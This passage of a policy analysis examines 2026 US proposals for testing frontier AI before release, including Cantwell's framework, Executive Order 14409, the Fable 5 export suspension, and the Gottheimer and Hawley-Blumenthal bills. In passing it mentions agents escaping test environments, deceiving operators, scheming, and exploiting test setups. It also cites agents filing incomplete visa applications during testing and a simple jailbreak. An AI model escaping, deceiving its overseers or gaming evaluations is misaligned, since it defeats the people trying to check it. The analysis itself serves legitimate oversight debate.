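On October 7, after the summer's incidents, Cantwell released a framework that goes much further. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) called it an evolution of her earlier work. Cantwell chaired the Senate Commerce Committee from 2021 to 2025, is now its senior Democrat, and may well chair it again when her party takes control of the Senate in January.

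Under her framework, NIST would write standards for AI systems capable of catastrophic harm, with safeguards proportionate to the risk. The listed dangers are cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, loss of human control, and agents that escape from secure testing environments, according to MeriTalk. Models would face heightened review if they have dangerous capabilities or can improve themselves in ways that might bypass safety controls. NIST would have to cover open-source models, which anyone can download and run, and update the standards as risks change.

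Government testers and independent experts would then test the models continuously, and developers would have to give them the access they need. Independent auditors would verify that a covered model met the federal safeguards before its developer released it. These audits would check the developer against a rule written by the government, unlike the compliance audits that Illinois will require.

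A committee aide told Roll Call that questions about biological or nuclear weapons might need national security expertise, while outside testers could examine whether agents deceive their operators or escape their test environments. Thurnherr and colleagues recommended a similar division of testing.

Cantwell's framework has no legislative text, and it leaves two of the five jobs unsettled. The aide said enforcement would be worked out in negotiations and could include civil or criminal penalties. The release decision is also vague. If an auditor finds a model falls short, the developer presumably may not release it, but someone has to hear an appeal and decide whether a small shortfall should delay a launch. The published accounts also don't say who would choose and pay the auditors.

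The audit before release is especially important for open-source models, because nobody can recall copies that people have already downloaded. If continuous testing revealed a serious danger in a model that runs only on its developer's computers, the developer could still restrict it.

In October, Senate Majority Leader John Thune was working without Cantwell on an AI bill that would compete with the framework. Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, has said that he would like "independent judges" to play a part in AI safety, but also that a federal standard must deal with the patchwork of state laws.

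Other proposals would share the drafting among more agencies or give NIST a narrower subject. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories and the defense, intelligence and health agencies jointly set hazard levels for AI, with required safeguards for each level. The levels would be modeled on the Energy Department's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories. Rep. Josh Gottheimer's Stop Rogue AI Act would have NIST write standards for organizations that use AI agents, with several layers of security, according to Crowell & Moring. Those standards would apply to customers, whose careless deployment could be dangerous even if the developer had met every test before release.

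### Two bills called the SAFE AI Act

Two unrelated proposals share the name SAFE AI Act. Senator Mark Warner announced his, the Safeguarding Against Fabricated Exploitation Through Artificial Intelligence Act, in July 2026. It deals only with child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without the subject's consent. Crowell & Moring's survey of pending bills describes the bill as a NIST-led process to test and verify AI models, which readers could easily mistake for general safety testing.

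The mechanism is still relevant to frontier testing. Sen. Mark Warner's *A Framework for America's AI Future* (2026) explains that NIST would lead the creation of tests and benchmarks for whether a model can generate such material. Developers could choose whether to submit their models, and a model that cannot generate the material would count as verified. Federal agencies could buy only verified models and would have to remove all others from their systems.

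Under the bill, NIST writes the standard and verifies the result, and the government enforces it through its purchasing decisions, without needing inspectors to issue fines. This puts strong pressure on companies that want federal contracts but none on those that don't, including small groups that release image models without commercial plans. For them, the bill relies on other provisions, such as a ban on software designed to get around a model's restrictions and a right for abuse survivors to sue.

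Warner's standard would also be hard to verify, because a tester's failure to get an image from a model doesn't show that the model will never produce one. Producing the worst of this material is a crime, so NIST would need a lawful way to infer whether a model can produce it without having the model do so.

Warner's separate bill, the Secure AI Development Act, would have the NSA lead mandatory tests of frontier models before release. A new Artificial Intelligence Risk Board at NIST would write and periodically revise the technical evaluations that determine which models count as frontier models, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026). Because the definition depends on how well a model performs dangerous tasks, someone would have to run the tests to know whether a model qualified, as with the benchmark threshold that Brundage and colleagues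 use.

On November 19, Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline of the House proposal, the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Act. The bill would require frontier developers to have safety frameworks and report incidents, with civil penalties for violations, and would create an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger, according to Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). States could adopt stricter rules. Maloy said the bill would bring in "an outside set of eyes" to check the companies' work.

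The proposal's title refers to federal evaluations, but the announcement does not name the agency that would conduct them or write the standard. Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking advice on the text and coordinating with the responsible committees. Their proposal is broader than Warner's SAFE AI Act but so far much less specific about how a test would work.

### Should a standards body only measure?

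NIST's supporters in industry tend to like that it does not regulate, and there is a good argument for keeping it that way. The center needs developers to show it unreleased models and be frank about their weaknesses, and a company may be less forthcoming with an inspector who can fine it. OpenAI's engineers had good reason to help the center with ChatGPT Agent, but they might have consulted lawyers first if the two flaws could have led to a penalty. NIST's reputation also rests on neutral measurement, and companies would lobby much harder over its tests if a bad score could keep a product off the market.

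The main objection is that measurement leaves the most important judgment to the companies. In a letter to Senate leaders on September 16, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies, asked Congress to let the government, "not AI companies", set mandatory safety standards. They argued that greater visibility into AI development would keep falling short without binding standards. For example, readers of the o1 evaluation learned that the model had solved 45% of the hacking challenges, but OpenAI alone decided what to do about that result.

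But the two positions conflict less than they seem to. The argument for frank cooperation is a reason to keep NIST out of enforcement, but not a reason to keep its standards voluntary, because another body can make them binding. NIST already works this way with cybersecurity. It publishes requirements for protecting sensitive government information on contractors' computers, and the Defense Department makes them binding by writing them into contracts. For years the department largely let contractors vouch for their own compliance. After audits found gaps, it began requiring outside certification for many contractors. So one agency can write the standards and another enforce them, provided that someone checks compliance.

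Keeping NIST out of enforcement would not protect it from politics. The Commerce Department's testing center has no regulatory power, yet it has lost two directors in a year and stopped publishing.

One proposal would require the center to evaluate frontier models before release but would not let it block them, and developers could go ahead if the center missed its deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) commented that such a requirement constrains developers only to the extent that the center has the capacity to do the evaluations. With its present budget, the center would often run out of time, and a developer would have little reason to help it finish. Cantwell's continuous testing would need even more staff. If Congress makes release depend on an evaluation, it has to pay for enough evaluators or let private ones do part of the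 work.

### Are the tests ready to become standards?

The Washington Examiner column *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* argues that Congress can't simply fund the center to run the tests because "the tests don't exist yet". It says testers can learn a great deal by attacking a model but still can't tell when they have done enough to call it safe. For this reason, the column supports licensing private verifiers, who it says could develop methods quickly and keep rebuilding them.

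The premise is largely right, but it applies to private verifiers as much as to the government, because a license would not help a firm run tests that haven't been invented. Competition among verifiers might speed up the research, but so might grants from a better-funded center.

Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies agent evaluations, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard process for testing how safely AI agents act in the real world. Older methods check only the end result, such as whether a flight booking is correct. An agent may have made a serious mistake along the way, which a tester would find only by examining every step. The steps also mattered more than the final answer in the Hugging Face incident.

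Benchmarks also become outdated. Less than two years after the institutes published o1's 45% score, Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a different hacking test. A rule that named a specific test and score would probably have been obsolete before NIST finished consulting on it.

Definitions can take even longer than tests. The Institute for Security and Technology points to a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents in critical infrastructure, which four years later still had no settled definition of an incident serious enough to report. The joint framework with AI hazard levels gives the agencies six months to agree on levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. That looks optimistic, given that nuclear regulators had decades of experience and a well-understood physical process to work from.

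NIST could still write a useful standard now if it concentrated on how developers test, and such rules would go out of date more slowly than scores. It could require a minimum effort to elicit a model's abilities, so that a company could not get a low score by barely trying. It could specify how to isolate a model during hacking tests and require complete records of what agents did. It could also require developers to report every test they ran, including the unfavorable ones. Developers could do much of this with existing practices, and NIST's January draft on benchmarks already covers part of it.

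NIST's standards would not determine when a model is too dangerous to release. A company could follow every procedure, discover an alarming capability and launch the model anyway. Congress or an agency would have to set the limit using incomplete evidence and expect to revise it, as OpenAI and its competitors already do in their own frameworks. Because the tests are immature, whoever sets the limit is likely to make mistakes, so their immaturity is not much of a reason to leave the decision to the companies.

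### The example developer and NIST

Suppose the example developer has signed an agreement like OpenAI's. With 45 days left, it could give the center its model and ask the staff to attack the safeguards, which the developer's own capability test did not examine. If the staff found a way around the safeguards, they would tell the company privately. The company could fix the problem, postpone the launch or go ahead, and the public might never hear of the finding. Without an agreement, the company would not have to tell the center that the model existed.

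Under Cantwell's framework, the model would presumably face heightened review if it were found capable of a serious cyberattack. Outside testers would probably have seen the model earlier, since testing would be continuous, and an auditor would have to confirm the safeguards before release. If 45 days were not enough, the launch would be delayed. Cantwell has yet to propose penalties for a company that ignores the auditor.

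Warner's SAFE AI Act would require the company to get NIST's verification before selling the model to federal agencies if the model could also generate images. The act would not address the hacking finding.

The House bill of the same name would require the company to have a safety framework, and outsiders would check its work. The emergency power might not apply before the launch date, because officials would need to find a serious and immediate danger, and a capability test alone may not show one.

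## Executive Order 14409: a classified NSA benchmark and thirty days of early access

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), mostly concerns defending government computers against hackers. Section 3, which covers AI models, gave the NSA the job of deciding which models are good enough at hacking to need early government attention, and it limited NIST to a consulting role. Developers take part only if they want to.

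### What section 3 provides

The Treasury secretary, the director of the NSA and the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian government networks, had 60 days to build a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack, and to choose the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director makes the determination after consulting several officials, including the national cyber director and the president's science adviser. The wording doesn't make clear whether this "determination" is the choice of threshold, the judgment about a particular model, or both, but nobody outside the administration has a say in either.

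The agencies are to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a company is not guaranteed to learn how its own model scored. The benchmark covers only hacking, so a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone design a pathogen would fall below the threshold as the order describes it.

The same officials had to design a voluntary framework with the developers. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, and the two can choose "trusted partners" together. These are outside organizations that get the model early so they can find and fix weaknesses in their own systems before attackers have the same tool. The order contains no criteria for choosing these partners. Another section mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local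 utilities as critical infrastructure operators that might get access to covered models.

The government's early access ends when the developer releases the model to its trusted partners. Public release comes later, after an interval the order does not specify. A developer that gave the government 30 days and its partners another 30 would launch publicly 60 days after first handing over the model. Because 30 days is a maximum, a developer could offer the government three days and still be taking part.

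The last clause of section 3 provides that nothing in the section authorizes a mandatory license, preclearance or permit for releasing AI models. The clause limits only section 3, and a later section preserves the powers agencies already hold under other laws. The order also creates no rights enforceable against the government in court, so a developer could not use the clause to defend itself there.

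### From 90 days to 30

Trump had planned to sign an earlier version on May 21. *AI Governance by Phone Call*, by Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), recounts how the White House canceled the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some invited executives were already flying to Washington. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser until March, had called the president that morning and reportedly passed on industry fears that a voluntary review could turn into licensing and slow American companies down. Trump told reporters that he didn't want to get in the way of the country's lead over China.

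He signed a nearly identical text 12 days later, according to *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026). The one significant change was a cut in the government's review period from 90 days to 30, according to LaCasse's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI, cybersecurity*.

Frazier and Rozenshtein supported the draft but conceded that 90 days would put participating companies at a disadvantage, because they would launch later than companies that didn't take part. Reviewers might also have struggled to keep up. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, pointed out that developers had recently released six models within three months. The shorter period eases both problems but leaves less time for testing, and the American and British institutes that tested o1 had already complained of having too little time.

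Administration officials also disagreed about how strict the order should be. LaCasse cites Politico's reporting that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted tighter restrictions on frontier models, while Sacks favored as few as possible. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, wanted roughly what the order became. Outside the government, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other allies of the president had called for mandatory tests. Anthropic and OpenAI's Altman praised the signed order, which is unsurprising because it gave their companies a way to work with the government without requiring anything of them.

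The best argument for such a mild order is that the government will look at powerful models anyway. Frazier and Rozenshtein warned in May that without a settled procedure, officials would get access through back channels on terms that changed from case to case, and in June officials did something close to that.

### A framework the public cannot read

The agencies finished the framework by the August 1 deadline, a White House official told Axios (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On August 4, officials presented the framework to a larger group that included Meta and Nvidia, and the companies present agreed to it, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026).

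The public has not seen the framework. The White House planned to give the details only to participating companies, Axios reported in *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The benchmarks and thresholds are classified, but the framework itself is not, according to Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026). The administration could therefore publish it but has chosen not to.

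Axios's *Scoop* (2026) reports, citing people briefed on the meetings, that the framework defines a covered model as closed-source, with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". Its exclusion of open models is a serious gap, because defenders need a head start more when nobody can recall a model after release.

There are good reasons to keep the benchmark secret, since a published test would show attackers which skills matter most and developers could train their models on it, as OpenAI feared had happened with Astra and ExploitBench. These reasons don't apply to the rest of the framework, which was supposed to set out confidentiality terms, security requirements and limits on what the government may do with the models. Those limits matter particularly for the NSA because it also breaks into foreign computers, and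 a model that finds unknown software flaws would help it do so.

The secrecy puts smaller companies at a disadvantage. A developer that was not at the briefing would have to decide whether to opt in without knowing the terms, a problem Semafor raised in *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objected that outsiders would not learn the criteria, the names of the trusted partners or the reasoning behind any result. By early September the secrecy had led to a lawsuit against federal agencies, which Hale (2026) reported in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. Critics alleged that the administration could use the framework to hide corruption. They have offered no public proof, but the secrecy also makes it hard for the administration to disprove the allegation.

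The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and the White House does not appear to have released it since. On October 16, the agencies involved (NIST, the NSA and CISA) issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents while training or testing AI agents, which National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) summarizes. They advise developers to expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses in their test environments, and to begin a run only after a structured risk assessment. The practices are a sensible response to the summer's break-ins, but they do not address which models the framework covers or what happens to those models.

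### The NSA as author and judge

The order's critics also object to the NSA's double role. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, published in October by the Federation of American Scientists (2026), a policy research group, argued that one official should not both set the standard and decide which models meet it. Because the process is classified, no outside expert can catch a mistake. If the NSA set its threshold too high, a dangerous model would escape attention without the public ever knowing, while too low a threshold would give officials early access to models that pose little risk.

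The federation would have the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centers as independent assessors. These are research organizations that work for the government under long-term agreements, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and parts of MITRE. Several have experience in cybersecurity and AI, staff with security clearances, and secure buildings. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI developers for money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, as they do in FedRAMP, the government's program for approving cloud services after an assessor examines them.

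The federation also wants NIST, in consultation with the NSA and CISA, to publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organization does. A water utility, for example, could then see whether it qualified. Published criteria would also address Frazier and Rozenshtein's worry about the May draft, that officials could favor some companies when choosing partners. Organizations without early access may be less prepared when the model becomes public.

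An extra assessor adds expense and delay, as the federation acknowledges. It considers both manageable because the centers already have the contracts, staff and facilities. This is a better argument about expense than about delay. Developers finish models a few weeks before they want to sell them, and if the assessors needed two weeks, many companies might decide not to volunteer.

The remedy would also create only partial independence. The centers don't need the developers' money, but they do need money from the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. They would be better placed to tell the NSA that its test had a technical flaw than that its threshold served its own interests. Publishing the trusted-partner criteria is the stronger half of the proposal, since it would cost little and require no declassification.

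### What the president can do without a new law

The order contains no penalties, but the executive branch has other ways to influence a release. The president could use them without waiting for Congress to make the NSA's review mandatory, as Senator Warner proposes.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president direct private industry for national defense and collect information from it. In October 2023, President Biden used it to make developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations report their training plans, security measures and safety-test results to the Commerce Department. The reports provided evidence about new models, but the rule set no passing mark and gave the government no power to stop a release. President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. A future president could revive the rule, but a company could argue that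 the act, which Congress wrote to support defense production, doesn't cover routine reports on commercial software.

Procurement gives the government leverage only over companies that want federal business. In February 2026 the Defense Department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that can cause a company to lose military contracts. The designation did not prevent Anthropic from releasing models to everyone else.

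Officials can act more quickly through informal pressure, such as calling a chief executive, hinting at an investigation or praising a rival. But this does not always work. In June the administration tried and failed to stop Anthropic from releasing a new model, according to an Axios report relayed by 9to5Mac. The administration then turned to export controls, the rules on what American companies may send to foreign countries and foreign nationals.

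### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in early June, days after Trump signed the order and well before its framework existed. Both are the same underlying model. According to Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Fable 5 was the public version with safeguards, and Mythos 5 went to a limited group with some of those safeguards lifted.

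At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department barring foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model without a license, whether they were abroad or in the United States. The company could not reliably separate foreign users from Americans at that scale, so it disabled both models for everyone. According to Mondaq, this was the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model.

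Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company believed officials had learned of a jailbreak for Fable 5, which essentially involved asking the model to read a set of code and fix its flaws. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration and found that the model had identified a few minor vulnerabilities, all previously known. It said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. Before the launch, the US government, the British institute and private testers had helped attack Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours in total without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the safeguards across a wide range of hacking tasks.

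That account comes from a company with a great deal to lose, and it covers only the evidence that officials chose to share. But it is right to compare Fable 5 with other models. If customers could get the same help from GPT-5.5, withdrawing Fable 5 did little for security, but if the jailbreak opened up capabilities that no other public model had, officials had reason to hurry.

Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* gives the government's side more weight. On that reading, officials who believe that a jailbreak could give foreigners dangerous capabilities should stop access first and argue about the technical merits later. This makes sense for a few days, when the possible harm is severe and hard to reverse, but less sense the longer the suspension lasts without a published finding.

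The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on June 30, 18 days after imposing them, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026). *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that access began returning the next day. S&P Global (2026) described the outcome as a partial reversal after about two and a half weeks of negotiations.

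In July, the House Foreign Affairs Committee questioned Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau. According to S&P Global, he said that no other department had reviewed the letter and that the law did not require such a review. He would not confirm a report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House about the models' safeguards, but he said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call". Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to the department's testing center.

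That answer weakens the argument that developers can safely be frank with the center because it does not regulate. The center's assessments may now contribute to an order that takes a product away from hundreds of millions of people.

### Whether Commerce had the power

The letter was an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it now needs a license for certain exports. Commerce has often used them to restrict sales of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) called this letter's breadth unprecedented because it covered every foreign national in the world.

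It is doubtful that using an AI model counts as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* bases its argument on the meaning of "release". Under the export rules, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States has made a "deemed export" to that person's country. Fable 5 users send prompts and get answers, but they never see the source code or the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Commerce has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and in 2016 it explained that potential access to technology is not a release.

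Commerce could reply that users can extract a model's abilities through distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on many of the original's answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers of doing this. Harvard Law Review considers the reply weak because the rules already exempt a similar case. Giving a foreigner a finished program in the United States is not a deemed export, even though engineers can sometimes work backward from the program to its source code.

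The letter also did not fit its legal basis well. Commerce cited a rule on military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, but applied the ban to citizens of every foreign country and did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models would support. It also cited a power to impose interim controls on emerging technology, but that power does not settle whether access to a model is an export. Other legal routes look no stronger. The Biden administration had planned an export category for model weights, but Trump's Commerce Department rescinded that rule in May 2025. Treasury's sanctions powers cover some cloud services, but Congress has barred their use against "informational materials", which may include a model's answers.

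The company Legion Legaltech sued over the directive on June 23. Commerce lifted the restrictions a week later, which makes it less likely that a court will ever settle the question. The government can still use this power, though its legal basis remains uncertain, and a developer that receives such a letter must decide within hours whether to obey.

The episode changed what "voluntary" means in Executive Order 14409. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but within ten days of Trump signing it, his administration had required a license for a model. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler used the license requirement to encourage companies to volunteer, replying that they now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of models if they don't follow the order's pathway.

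Criticism of this method came from several political directions. In *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance*, written for the conservative American Enterprise Institute, Bailey (2026) said that the country had no reliable way to measure frontier risk and no agreed process for acting on it. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the administration was making major policy through private letters to single companies. Anthropic says that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a transparent process set by statute. The export letter showed that the government can act quickly against a dangerous closed model, but not that it can tell which models are dangerous.

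### The Super Intelligence Force

The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump put under Jay Clayton on October 4, has 120 days, until about the beginning of February 2027, to send him recommendations. The report is to cover standards for advanced models, the possible harm from too much regulation, cybersecurity and civil liberties, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Hegseth is a member and Sacks an outside participant, so the disagreements over the May draft will probably continue inside the group.

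The Force has no power of its own over releases. At its first meeting it set up committees on incident reporting, critical infrastructure, and law enforcement, and gave Sacks' council of science advisers a study of AI risks, according to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are 'Realities' Of The AI Race*. It is also considering whether the law should require developers to report hacking incidents and security breaches to the government. That would give officials better information after an incident, but a duty to test before release would be a separate step, and Clayton has said much less about it.

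Clayton has described the government's role as "the cop on the beat". MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026) reports his example, in which officials told Anthropic to help affected organizations repair their systems after its agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during testing. This was informal pressure again, and a company under close scrutiny had strong reason to comply. Representative Lori Trahan, the sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, told CNN that the Force lacked a durable strategy backed by Congress. Its findings could still shape a bill, but the president can dissolve it at any time.

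### What the order would mean for the example developer

With 45 days left before the public launch, the example developer could ask the government whether its model is covered. The order sets no deadline for the answer. If the NSA took five days and the company then gave the government the full 30 days of access, trusted partners would have ten days with the model before launch, which is not long for a hospital or a utility to find and repair its weaknesses. The company could instead give the government ten days and the partners 30, or postpone the launch. Under the May draft, a full government review would have taken twice the time available.

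The company could also decide not to ask, and the order sets no penalty for that. But the hacking test did not cover the safeguards. If someone showed officials a way around them a few days after the launch, Commerce could send the kind of letter that Anthropic received. A company that could not tell its foreign users from its American ones would have to take the model offline for everyone, then negotiate without knowing what result would satisfy the government.

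If the developer instead planned to publish the model's weights, the framework apparently would not apply, and an export letter sent after the launch would come too late.

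## Bills that would require government testing before release

Under Executive Order 14409, a developer can decline to show the government its model. Two bipartisan bills would remove that choice and make release depend on a federal agency's review. The American AI Security Act would have the NSA review powerful models before release, and the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would give the Energy Department a similar role. So far, American officials have held back a model only with improvised tools such as the export letter to Anthropic.

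A now-defunct bill from December 2024 would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office to evaluate models for national security risks, and would have banned the deployment of risky ones, according to AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies. Both newer bills will lapse if they don't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so their sponsors will probably have to introduce them again.

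### The American AI Security Act

Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, announced the bill in September 2026 and introduced it on November 10 with Mike Lawler, a New York Republican. Gottheimer is the senior Democrat on the House subcommittee that oversees the NSA. When Trump signed the executive order in June, Gottheimer called it a step in the right direction but said its "purely voluntary nature lacks real teeth" (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order*, 2026).

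Under the bill, as MeriTalk describes it, the Commerce Department would write the regulations in coordination with the Defense Department, the NSA and other officials. Before first releasing a covered model, a developer would give the NSA access to it, along with information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone build chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days to do the review and could take 30 more. The developer could generally deploy the model only after carrying out the NSA's recommendations. If the government did not finish its review in time, the developer could deploy the model without waiting.

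Commerce would write the standard, and the NSA would run the tests and largely control the release. In an interview reported in CBS News' *N.J. Rep. Josh Gottheimer calls for artificial intelligence guardrails with bipartisan bill*, Gottheimer said that the government should test new models and tell developers either "This is OK" or "Make these changes". Developers would have to follow the NSA's recommendations before they could sell a model, so the recommendations would in effect be orders. If the NSA found a danger that nobody knew how to fix, its recommendation could amount to a ban. Commerce's regulations would need to say whether the NSA may impose one and who hears an appeal.

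A developer would also have to repeat the process before deploying a model with "substantial modifications". Without such a rule, a company could get a weak version cleared and then improve it. But developers change their models constantly, often to make them safer, and a broad reading of "substantial" would discourage them from fixing a model quickly.

The NSA's list of dangers covers what an attacker could do with a model. It does not obviously cover a model that strays from its task, as in the Hugging Face incident. A review before release would also come too late to prevent harm during testing.

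### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed a bill in late September 2025. It would create an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program in the Energy Department within 90 days of becoming law. Any developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

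A developer would have to give the department the model's weights, code, training data and architectural details on request. The department would use them to estimate the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents", which include attacks on infrastructure, the use of AI as a weapon by foreign adversaries, loss of control, "scheming behavior", and serious erosion of civil liberties or economic competition. Some of the tests would be classified. The department's staff would have to attack each model with techniques at least as strong as the jailbreaks they expect from real attackers. Where feasible, they would also arrange independent assessments and blind evaluations.

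The developer would get a formal report on the risks. It could not deploy the model or publish its weights unless it complied with the program, and a violation would cost at least $1 million a day.

Developers would therefore have to comply with the program before release, but their models would not have to reach any set score. A developer that handed over everything and then received an alarming report could apparently still launch. The bill is better understood as a way to find out how dangerous these models are. Within 360 days, the energy secretary would have to use the test results to recommend a permanent system to Congress, covering standards, certification and licensing. The secretary would also have to develop options for oversight, possibly including nationalization, in case superintelligence seemed likely to arise. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed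 it.

Gathering evidence before setting a limit makes sense, since nobody yet knows what the limit should be. But a company could lawfully release a model after an alarming report, and the government would need some other power to stop it.

It is doubtful that the minimum fine would deter the largest companies, though Biometric Update considers the fine high enough to do so. The example developer's revenue averaged about $7.3 million a day over the past 36 months, and the minimum fine would take about a seventh of that. If the new model brought in more than $1 million a day, the company could come out ahead by releasing it early and paying the fine. The bill sets no maximum, so the deterrent would depend on how far penalties exceeded the minimum.

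The threshold of 10^26 operations could also miss dangerous models, because better training methods can make a model more capable without using more computing power. The energy secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution. This requirement would prevent the department from extending its own reach, but it would probably also cause the threshold to lag behind the technology.

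Daniel Ho of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI says testing before deployment is important but "not enough". He wants lawmakers to combine it with reports of harmful events after release, so that the government can learn about the technology as people use it. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill requires yearly updates to Congress but no standing system for such reports.

### What changes when the tester can hold back a release

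When the British institute reported on Astra, its readers had to decide what to do about the finding. An agency that can hold back a release is responsible for the consequences of its own results, which is likely to affect how it tests.

An official who clears a model that later helps an attacker will have to explain the decision to Congress, while one who delays a harmless model for a month rarely will, because nobody can identify the customers who would have benefited. The NSA would also not pay for the changes it recommended. Both are reasons to expect it to ask for more than is necessary. But political pressure could easily push the other way, since the NSA's director works for a president who is wary of slowing American companies down. It is hard to predict which pressure would be stronger, and this could change with each administration.

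Developers would also test differently. The American AI Security Act would have them send the NSA information about their own safety tests. A company that expects a bad result to delay its launch has a reason to skip the harshest tests or stop testing early. OpenAI chose to double-check Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, but a company facing a review might choose not to. Commerce could reduce the problem with binding rules on how developers test, of the kind NIST could write now.

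#### Liability for a wrong clearance

If a cleared model contributed to a disaster, victims would probably struggle to sue the government. Federal law generally protects agencies from damages claims over decisions that involve policy judgment. In 1984 the Supreme Court applied this protection to aviation regulators who had certified a Boeing 707 after checking only part of the work. A fire on that aircraft had killed more than 120 people. In 1988 the Court let a family's suit over a polio vaccine go ahead because the family alleged that officials had licensed the vaccine without data that the rules required. The two cases suggest that a testing agency would have an incentive to keep its procedures flexible to protect itself from lawsuits, even though detailed and binding procedures would make its tests more reliable.

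The developer's liability matters more in practice. A company whose cleared model caused harm would cite the clearance in court. If Congress made clearance a complete defense, developers would have less reason to look for dangers that the NSA had missed. If clearance carried no legal weight, they would bear the cost of the review without any legal benefit. Treating clearance as one piece of evidence among others seems the most sensible rule, particularly as neither 30 nor 60 days is long enough to find every danger.

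#### Secrecy

If a test is classified, the developer may be told to change its model without being told why. Some of its staff may have security clearances, but the engineers who have to change the model may not, and they can't easily fix a weakness that nobody is allowed to describe to them. The developer would also find it difficult to appeal a decision based on secret evidence.

A mandatory testing law would probably raise some of the same questions as the existing framework. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, asks whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction could have kept Astra from the British institute, whose test found a problem that OpenAI's had not. A company that dislikes the current terms can refuse to take part, but under a mandatory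 law it would have to accept the terms or keep the model off the market. A statute could improve on the current framework, though, by making the terms public.

Testing agencies would also become targets for spies. Gottheimer's bill would give the NSA "full access" to models, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would let the Energy Department demand the models' weights. Each additional copy of the weights gives a thief another place to steal them. Testers could reduce the danger by working on the developer's computers, as long as the developer could not watch the tests and train its model to pass them.

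### Release by default

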